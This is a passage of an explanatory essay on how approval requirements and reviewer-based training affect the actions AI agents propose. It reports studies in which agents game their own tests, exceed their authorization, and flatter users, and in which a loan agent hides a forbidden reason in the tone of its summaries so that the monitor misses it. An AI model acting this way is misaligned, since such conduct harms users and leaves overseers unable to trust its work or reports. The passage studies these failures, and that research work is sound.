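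The doubling is based on only 60 agents that posted anything, 40 with the notice (6.3%) and 20 without it (3.2%). The published percentages imply that 43 of the 60 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which posted only slightly more often with the notice (24 agents, compared with 19). Among the other six models, the number of agents that posted rose from 1 to 16, so most of the increase came from models that otherwise hardly used the chat. Every post broke the rule against discussing tasks, so the notice made agents more open about problems and also more likely to break that rule.

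The table shows how often agents cheated.

| What the scripted teammate did | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Said it had cheated | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Said nothing | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| Said it had reported the bad test | 59.0% | 52.4% |

Across all teams, cheating fell by nearly 6 percentage points. Nearly all of the fall must come from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, where it averages about 13 points, because the two Claude models never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol always did and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did. An effect that large would matter, but the comparison was exploratory, and the notice was about the chat, not the code where the cheating took place.

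An auditor who reviews the code is closer to the reviewer in an approval requirement. In an earlier study that the paper summarizes, a note that an auditor would review an agent's file changes had only weak effects on cheating, but telling agents that the specification takes priority over the tests did help prevent it. The instructions in the newer experiment stated that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, so an agent might reasonably have predicted that passing tests would satisfy a reviewer, in which case the prospect of rejection would not have restrained it.

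The auditor also had no stated power to refuse anything. A parks manager who knows that someone reads the department's messages is in a different position from one who needs approval.

### A change in wording

Being observed may change how an agent writes without changing what it recommends. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed whether AI is conscious, and varied only a notice about who was observing. Their main measure was vocabulary variety, the number of different words divided by the total number.

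Between the first and last rounds, this ratio rose by 24.9% among agents whose notice said that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating them, and by 20.6% among agents whose notice said that nobody was. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The only significant difference was between the first group and agents told that researchers were the intended audience but weren't monitoring them. The ratio for these agents rose by 17.7%, and their messages were about 3% longer than those of the other groups.

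Agents told that an automated system was monitoring them fell in between, at 22.2%. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo take this as a sign that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones, but the evidence is very weak because this group didn't differ significantly from any other. They also report that in a repeat run, the averages for four of the conditions were within half a point of the first run's. That is surprisingly close, because individual debates varied so much that gaps of about two points would be normal.

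In their messages, the monitored agents appeared to take the same philosophical positions as the unmonitored agents, but they arranged them in numbered lists with bold headings. If this carries over to approval requirements, an agent that expects a reviewer might submit the same proposal in a more formal style. That could mislead a reviewer who takes careful formatting as a sign of careful thought.

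### Choosing which answer to defend

Research on AI debate bears more directly on how an agent chooses what to propose. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had strong models argue for answers before a weaker model acting as judge. Earlier experiments had usually assigned each model an answer, but in this paper's "open consultancy", a single model picks the answer it will defend. In "open debate", one model picks an answer and a second argues for the alternative.

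Kenton and colleagues found that the judge accepted wrong answers less often in open debate than in open consultancy. This suggests that a reviewer benefits from hearing an opponent when the proposer chooses what to propose. But this result concerns the judge and doesn't show that expecting an opponent led the model to choose better. Researchers could test whether expecting a skeptical judge improves the model's choice by asking the same questions with and without a judge and comparing how often the model picks the correct answer.

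### Proposals that come back for revision

In *Think Before You Act* (2026), software reviewed agents' proposals and could send them back. Some agents handled customer service for a simulated airline or phone company under a written policy. Before an agent could change a customer's record, or give up on a phone customer's problem, a "decision gate" checked the proposed step. Ordinary code checked facts such as dates and amounts, and a separate model answered yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If the gate found a problem, it discarded the proposal and sent the agent an explanation.

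The agent then had one or two chances to revise, and its next proposal after that went ahead unchecked. The gate could therefore delay an action but not permanently block it. A third set of tasks had no written policy, so the gate used generic checks, such as whether the user had asked for the action.

The table counts the agents whose success rate rose or fell when the gate was in place.

| Tasks | Agents | Solved in all three attempts | Solved in at least one of three attempts |
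|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | 8 | 8 up | 8 up |
| Airline | 6 | 4 up, 2 down | 4 up, 1 unchanged, 1 down |
| No written policy | 9 | 9 up | 4 up, 5 down |

The gains were largest for the phone company, where the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Agents often gave up on these customers too early, and the gate listed the steps they hadn't tried. Review probably helped here mainly by making agents do more, whereas discussions of approval usually focus on stopping actions. But the gain disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer, with the share changing by −1.8 points (confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

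Another test separated the effect of the gate's feedback from that of a chance to reconsider. Without a gate, GPT-4.1 solved 26% of the airline tasks in all three attempts. Sending back every proposed change once, right or wrong, raised this only to 28%, while the full gate raised it to 40%. For gpt-oss-120b, the full gate, sending back every change, and sending changes back at random each raised the figure from 32% to 42%. GPT-4.1 apparently needed feedback on what was wrong, whereas gpt-oss-120b improved just from having to propose the action again. The gpt-oss-120b result resembles Liu's finding that a compulsory delay helped judges about as much as writing reasons did.

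The gate's questions also did not flag 42 of the 101 incorrect changes that the researchers examined, because they covered the company's policy but not what the customer had asked for. In the same way, a parks director who checks only whether a request follows the spending rules could approve a new pump for the wrong park.

### Why revision isn't anticipation

The decision gate can't show whether agents propose better actions when they expect review. The researchers left the agents' instructions unchanged, so the agents weren't told about the gate. The software also removed the gate's feedback from the conversation after each revision, so an agent had no record of a refusal when it made its next proposal. All of the improvement therefore came from the review itself.

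None of the experiments described here randomly assigns an approval requirement and compares what agents propose with and without it. The decision gate would make such an experiment fairly easy. Researchers could give some agents no gate, tell others that a gate will check their proposals, and tell a third group that a gate exists but approves everything. They would then compare the first proposals, made before the gate had acted on any of them. If agents who expected a check proposed fewer bad actions than those told that everything would be approved, they would be responding to the prospect of refusal. If both groups proposed fewer bad actions than the agents with no gate, having to submit a proposal would itself be having an effect. Researchers would also need to count the sound actions each group proposed, because an agent could avoid bad proposals by proposing nothing.

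The effect would presumably depend on how strict the agent expects the reviewer to be. Human reviewers might give it little reason to hold back. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%). With a 45% chance of rejection and no submission cost, an agent following the submission rule described earlier would still submit a bad action unless the penalty for a refusal was more than about 1.2 times the benefit of approval.

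### Acting without asking

An approval requirement can't stop an action that the agent doesn't submit for approval. Developers' figures on permission prompts, such as the approval rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code, don't measure how often this happens, because they count only actions that reach a prompt.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 286 tasks, each of which combines a user's instruction with a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code there under the user's name, then reports the correct fix. The test environment never blocks unauthorized actions, but the agent can message a simulated user at any time, and that user refuses any unauthorized action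 the agent asks about.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations and was unrelated to how many tasks an agent completed.

Zhang and colleagues measured a 19.2% rate of overstepping in tasks they built from 44 documented cases of it, with added pressures such as vague instructions or misleading messages. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, so their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them goes too far. However, the measured rate counts only the unauthorized actions listed for each task, so it misses any others.

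Overstepping seems to depend heavily on the situation. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of cases. If overstepping happened at random in 19.2% of runs, nearly half of the cases would have included it at least once. The same agents must therefore tend to overstep on the same tasks. An approval rule that covers those situations could prevent many violations without making the agent ask about everything.

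Raising reasoning effort from low to high barely changed how often agents overstepped overall, from 19.3% of runs to 19.1%. The rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Making models reason or justify their tool calls before acting has also had mixed results.

Agents contacted the user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of these runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The lower rate may reflect a benefit of asking, but many agents asked too late for the answer to prevent their first violation. In 214 (68.4%) of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user at some point, it made no contact until after the first violation.

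In the published counts, agents contacted the user before any violation in 2,034 runs and overstepped in 99 of them (5%). They overstepped in 1,216 of the other 4,830 runs (25%). This gap exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps immediately never has a chance to ask first. More cautious agents may also ask more and overstep less. But the gap is large enough to justify a randomized test in which some agents must ask before acting and others may decide for themselves.

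Nothing in this benchmark's setup required the agents to ask for approval, so they had to infer from an ordinary request what they were allowed to do. A clear rule might prevent many of these failures, since the few models that DelegationBench tested with a written policy nearly always correctly identified when to ask.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

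### When a model hands over the decision

Many approval arrangements leave it to the agent to decide when it needs a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare this decision with a simple ideal. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, w the cost of a wrong action and h the cost of a person's time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, while escalating to a person always costs h. The agent should therefore escalate when

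p < 1 − h/w

If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models prediction problems based on real human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each problem came with a simple statistical rule and its accuracy. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

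These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means the model would probably escalate most decisions even if the rule were always right. Model size did not predict the threshold well. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a higher threshold of 91%, but the larger of two Qwen models had a higher threshold than the smaller one.

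A company that replaced one model with another could see its reviewers' workload change sharply, even if its instructions stayed the same. If the number of approval requests fell, managers might conclude that the new model made fewer doubtful decisions, when it was just carrying out more of them without requesting approval.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, let them reason longer, or did both. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the formula's.

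| What the researchers changed | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allowed more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone had no effect on Qwen, perhaps because the model had no information about the drawbacks of requesting approval. A parks manager knows from experience how much trouble a form causes and how much trivial requests annoy the director. A model may need to be told about these drawbacks and also to reason enough to take them into account.

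Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples was even more effective. The examples showed how to read the accuracy from the problem and calculate the expected cost. The trained model almost always made the recommended choice, even on film recommendations, which the training had left out. But the accuracy, the most difficult number, was given in the problem. When the researchers removed it, the model made up its own estimates and its score fell to about 84%.

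In practice, agents are rarely told how reliable they are and have to judge this themselves. In 66% of 304 comparisons, the eight models' willingness to act implied that they overestimated their own accuracy. An overconfident agent may not ask for approval in the cases where a reviewer would be most useful.

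## Training an AI agent on a reviewer's approval

The agents behind the decision gate had their proposals reviewed only after developers had finished training the underlying models. A developer can instead make approval part of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions and receives a score for them, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. If the reward is a reviewer's approval, the model may come to propose mostly what the reviewer would accept.

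Training on a reviewer's approval makes the proposals she dislikes unlikely, even if the agent doesn't fear a refusal or find writing tiresome. Similarly, a parks manager who has worked for the same director for twenty years may stop thinking of projects the director would turn down. The agent's habit should also outlast the approval requirement, unless further training changes it. By contrast, most of the clinicians' improvement disappeared within a year of the prompts being switched off. The agent can learn the reviewer's standards only as they appear in her ratings. If she tends to approve weak projects with attractive descriptions, it will learn to propose those.

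### Choosing what an overseer would rate highest

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. According to his definition, given in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, such an agent picks the action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection". He contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which scores outcomes with a formula and picks the action it predicts will lead to the best score. A goal-directed irrigation agent whose formula counts only water use might let the grass die. An approval-directed one would predict how the director would rate that plan, and presumably drop it.

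Christiano hopes that with approval-directed agents, nobody would have to specify a complete and correct goal in advance. A powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its designers and hide what it was doing. He expects approval-directed agents to fail less severely, so that a bored overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a mediocre agent rather than a hostile one. The overseer could also approve corrections to the agent's design.

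The main objection is that the overseer has to understand the action. An approval-directed chess agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepts that such an agent acts only on ideas that look good to both the agent and the overseer, and he wants to improve the overseer's abilities along with the agent's. More worryingly, an agent that searches through enough actions may find some that the overseer rates highly by mistake. The words "upon reflection" help in theory, since she might notice the mistake if she thought for long enough, but people who rate outputs for training often have only a few minutes.

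The rating scale also affects what the agent chooses. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and an overseer who knows whether it will. If she gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the agent drives across. It would stay put if she gave a fatal mistake a much lower rating than a small delay. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse has the same problem, because she gives a slightly wasteful project and a disastrous one the same refusal.

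### Rewarding one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a version of this idea into a training method. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for behaviour its designers wouldn't want. They were most concerned about multi-step hacks, because an early step can change how later ones are scored, and a person who looks at each step separately may not see the plan.

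In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent towards actions that maximize

reward now + expected later rewards

Training can therefore reinforce an early action that earns nothing itself, as long as it leads to higher rewards later. This is how an agent learns to sacrifice a chess piece, but it is also how it learns to interfere with its own evaluation. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", drops the later rewards and replaces them with the overseer's opinion:

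reward now + overseer's approval

The reviewer's approval is her estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, and she gives it without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to her when the agent takes it.

Suppose the parks manager first decides how to measure the success of his irrigation system, then installs it and receives a bonus based on that measure. If he learns from the bonus, he will learn to choose an easy measure. Under MONA, the director would rate his choice of measure by itself, and the later bonus would not affect how he learned to choose one.

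### An agent that sets its own test

The main experiment gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same two jobs. For each programming problem, the model first wrote ten tests, each of which stated an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Another model had scored the tests for being valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each training method ten times. (They also told the model to be a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well to leave much room for improvement.)

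Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's score could influence how the model learned to write tests. In ordinary training that influence was strong, because the test score counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. A valid test with the wrong answer directly took about 0.007 off the total, while a test that the program failed took off 0.1. The model therefore had a much stronger incentive to write tests its program could pass than to write good ones.

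After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to exploit this. When the task was to write a program that sorts a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. It then submitted a program that returned the list unchanged, which passed every test. The MONA agent submitted a program that sorted the list. A small penalty for long programs had made the shortcut more attractive, though it saved only eight characters, worth 0.016 points.

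Across the evaluation problems, the ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on the tests each had written for itself, but lower on good tests that neither had seen. A reviewer who looked only at the scores on the agents' own tests would have preferred the worse agent. The training rule changed what the agent proposed, even though the reviewer of the tests applied the same standard to both agents.

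It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests, since trivial ones are also valid and correct. When Daniel Filan pressed him on this in an interview (Filan, 2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, said that the model scoring the tests probably also gave fuller ones higher scores, despite its instructions, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He expected that even then the agent would have kept its initial habit of writing varied tests, because nothing in the training would have discouraged it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that MONA removes an incentive to write bad tests, but weaker evidence that it creates an incentive to write good ones.

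MONA also does not stop the agent from cheating within a single step. Sometimes an agent wrote a program that listed each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long programs mostly dealt with this.

### Hiding a reason from the reviewer

In a second experiment, the agent had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first summarized each application, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

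The ordinary agent made nearly perfect decisions and almost never triggered the monitor. English applicants were labeled for rejection in the data, and the agent had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for them than for Welsh applicants. When the researchers switched only the nationality on an application, the agent's accuracy dropped sharply. The MONA agent reached about 70% accuracy, the best possible without using nationality, and switching the nationality made no difference.

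A reviewer would find this tailoring very hard to detect, because every sentence in the summary could be true. The monitor seems to have contributed little to it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone of the summary. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

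The hidden signals returned when the approval depended on results. The researchers passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used that decision's score as the approval instead of asking a model to rate the summary. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy with the tone of its summaries. The overseer must therefore judge how useful a step looks before seeing its results. In the forecasting tournament, people judged on outcomes were more accurate than people judged on process, but they couldn't influence how the organizers scored them. By contrast, the loan agent's summary could carry a forbidden reason into a decision that still scored well.

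A third experiment tested longer plans in a simple grid. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the round when it detected a box going in. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Ordinary training taught it to do this, but MONA didn't. MONA also removed the habit from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. But the approval in this experiment came from a program that already had the intended solution, and few real overseers are that well informed.

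### Why a brilliant plan may earn nothing

Under MONA, a step whose value the overseer can't see gets a low rating, and the success it would have led to doesn't count, so training doesn't reinforce it. This keeps out harmful plans that she wouldn't recognize as harmful, but also good plans that she doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

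A human proposer who expects rejection may hold back a good idea and propose it when a new director arrives. An agent trained with MONA may never form the idea, so nobody could recover the lost proposals by asking the agent what it had held back. That would make this form of chilling even harder to measure than the usual kind.

How much this matters depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible plan if the overseer has perfect foresight. If her approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. She can also get help, for instance from a prediction market on whether a step will lead to a good outcome. But traders in the loan example might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and lead her to approve the trick she wanted to prevent.

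The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they expect developers can still catch and correct most reward hacking. They see it as preparation for agents whose plans people can't follow. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent could explain a novel plan to the overseer before she rates it. This would recover some good proposals, but the researchers warn in the paper that explanations also give the agent another way to win approval for a bad step.

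Filan raised a related objection by the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who estimates an action's future value is imagining its outcome, and she can imagine it wrongly. Suppose an agent has to write a book, and she approves the first paragraph because she pictures a bestseller. If the book she pictures is propaganda for AI and she doesn't notice, even training on a single step rewards the agent for starting it. MONA removes the reward for carrying out a deceptive plan over time, but the agent still benefits from a step that looks better than it is.

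### When raters prefer agreement

Chatbots that tell users they are right are the most familiar example of a step that looks better than it is. MONA can't prevent this, because the flattery takes only one reply. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to raise its score from that model. Farquhar and colleagues cite 2024 research in which this kind of training taught language models to mislead people.

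In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how a bias in the ratings can grow. They consider answers that either endorse or correct a user's false belief. If raters favour agreement, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes any answer with a high predicted reward more likely.

Let p be the share of answers that agreed with the false belief before this training, and suppose that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another. Let w be how much more weight training gives to an agreeing answer than to a correction. After training, the share that agrees is

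pw / (pw + 1 − p)

Doubling the strength of the training squares w. The table shows the results if, under mild training, w is 3 when raters favour agreement and one-third when they favour correction.

| Agreed before training | Raters favour | After mild training | After training twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agreement | 56% | 79% |
| 30% | Correction | 13% | 5% |
| 1% | Agreement | 3% | 8% |

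A modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model because training repeatedly pushes in the same direction. The third row shows a much smaller effect in a model that already has high confidence in the facts, since it produces few agreeing answers to reinforce.

The average rating can also be misleading. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth is charming enough to earn 5. Corrections then average 1 point and agreeing answers 0.5. If each point multiplies an answer's weight by 1.2, the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, from 30% to 29%, but if each point triples the weight, their share rises to 78%, because the charming answers outweigh all the others combined. So a reviewer who is right about most proposals could still teach an agent to specialize in the few kinds that fool her.

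An agent could produce the same effect without being trained on approval. In a method called best-of-N, a model drafts several answers and software picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Shapira and colleagues show that selecting answers this way also increases undesirable behaviour if that behaviour is common among the highest-scoring drafts. A coding agent would be doing much the same thing if it drafted twenty plans and submitted the one its user seemed most likely to approve.

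In their experiments, the reward often differed between agreeing with a user and correcting them, and this difference shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. The researchers also derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. Someone still has to identify which beliefs are false, which is fairly easy for arithmetic but hard for a user's belief that the irrigation system will pay for itself.

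Shapira and colleagues study answers to mistaken users, so applying their result to proposed actions is an inference. It seems reasonable, because a user who asks for help with a plan has usually shown which plan she prefers, and an agent trained on her approval could learn to propose that plan. The proposer in the pandering model knows that the other project is better, whereas a trained agent may never have considered a better alternative.

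### Training for justifications that a weaker checker can verify

A developer could try to reward justifications that hold up when someone checks them, rather than ones that please the reviewer. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model called the prover writes a solution, and a weaker model called the verifier estimates whether it is correct. Sometimes the prover has to write a convincing argument for a wrong answer instead, and the verifier trains on both kinds of solution. Ideally, the verifier learns to accept every correct solution the prover writes when it is honest, and to reject every wrong one, however persuasive.

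This training differs from ordinary approval training because the verifier practises against deliberate attempts to fool it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that such training also made solutions easier to check for people with limited time. But their model solved 60% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a loss they called the legibility tax.

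Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" trains only to find the right answer. A "translator" then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. The table shows the results on 1,024 similar maths problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
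|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 9.6% |
| Trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |

Training for checkable solutions more than doubled the original model's accuracy, but left it far below what training for correctness alone achieved. Dividing the work avoided almost all of this loss. Kim and Lee suggest that part of the loss may have occurred because the single model had to start writing its proof without reasoning first. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured.

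Both versions of the game need training problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could label the wrong arguments for the verifier's training. School mathematics has such answers, but a verifier trained on it might be a poor judge of a proposal to rebuild a park, which has no answer key.

Dividing the work also removes the chance to reconsider an answer while justifying it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when the case for it turns out to be weak, like an assistant writing up a project that the parks manager has already chosen.
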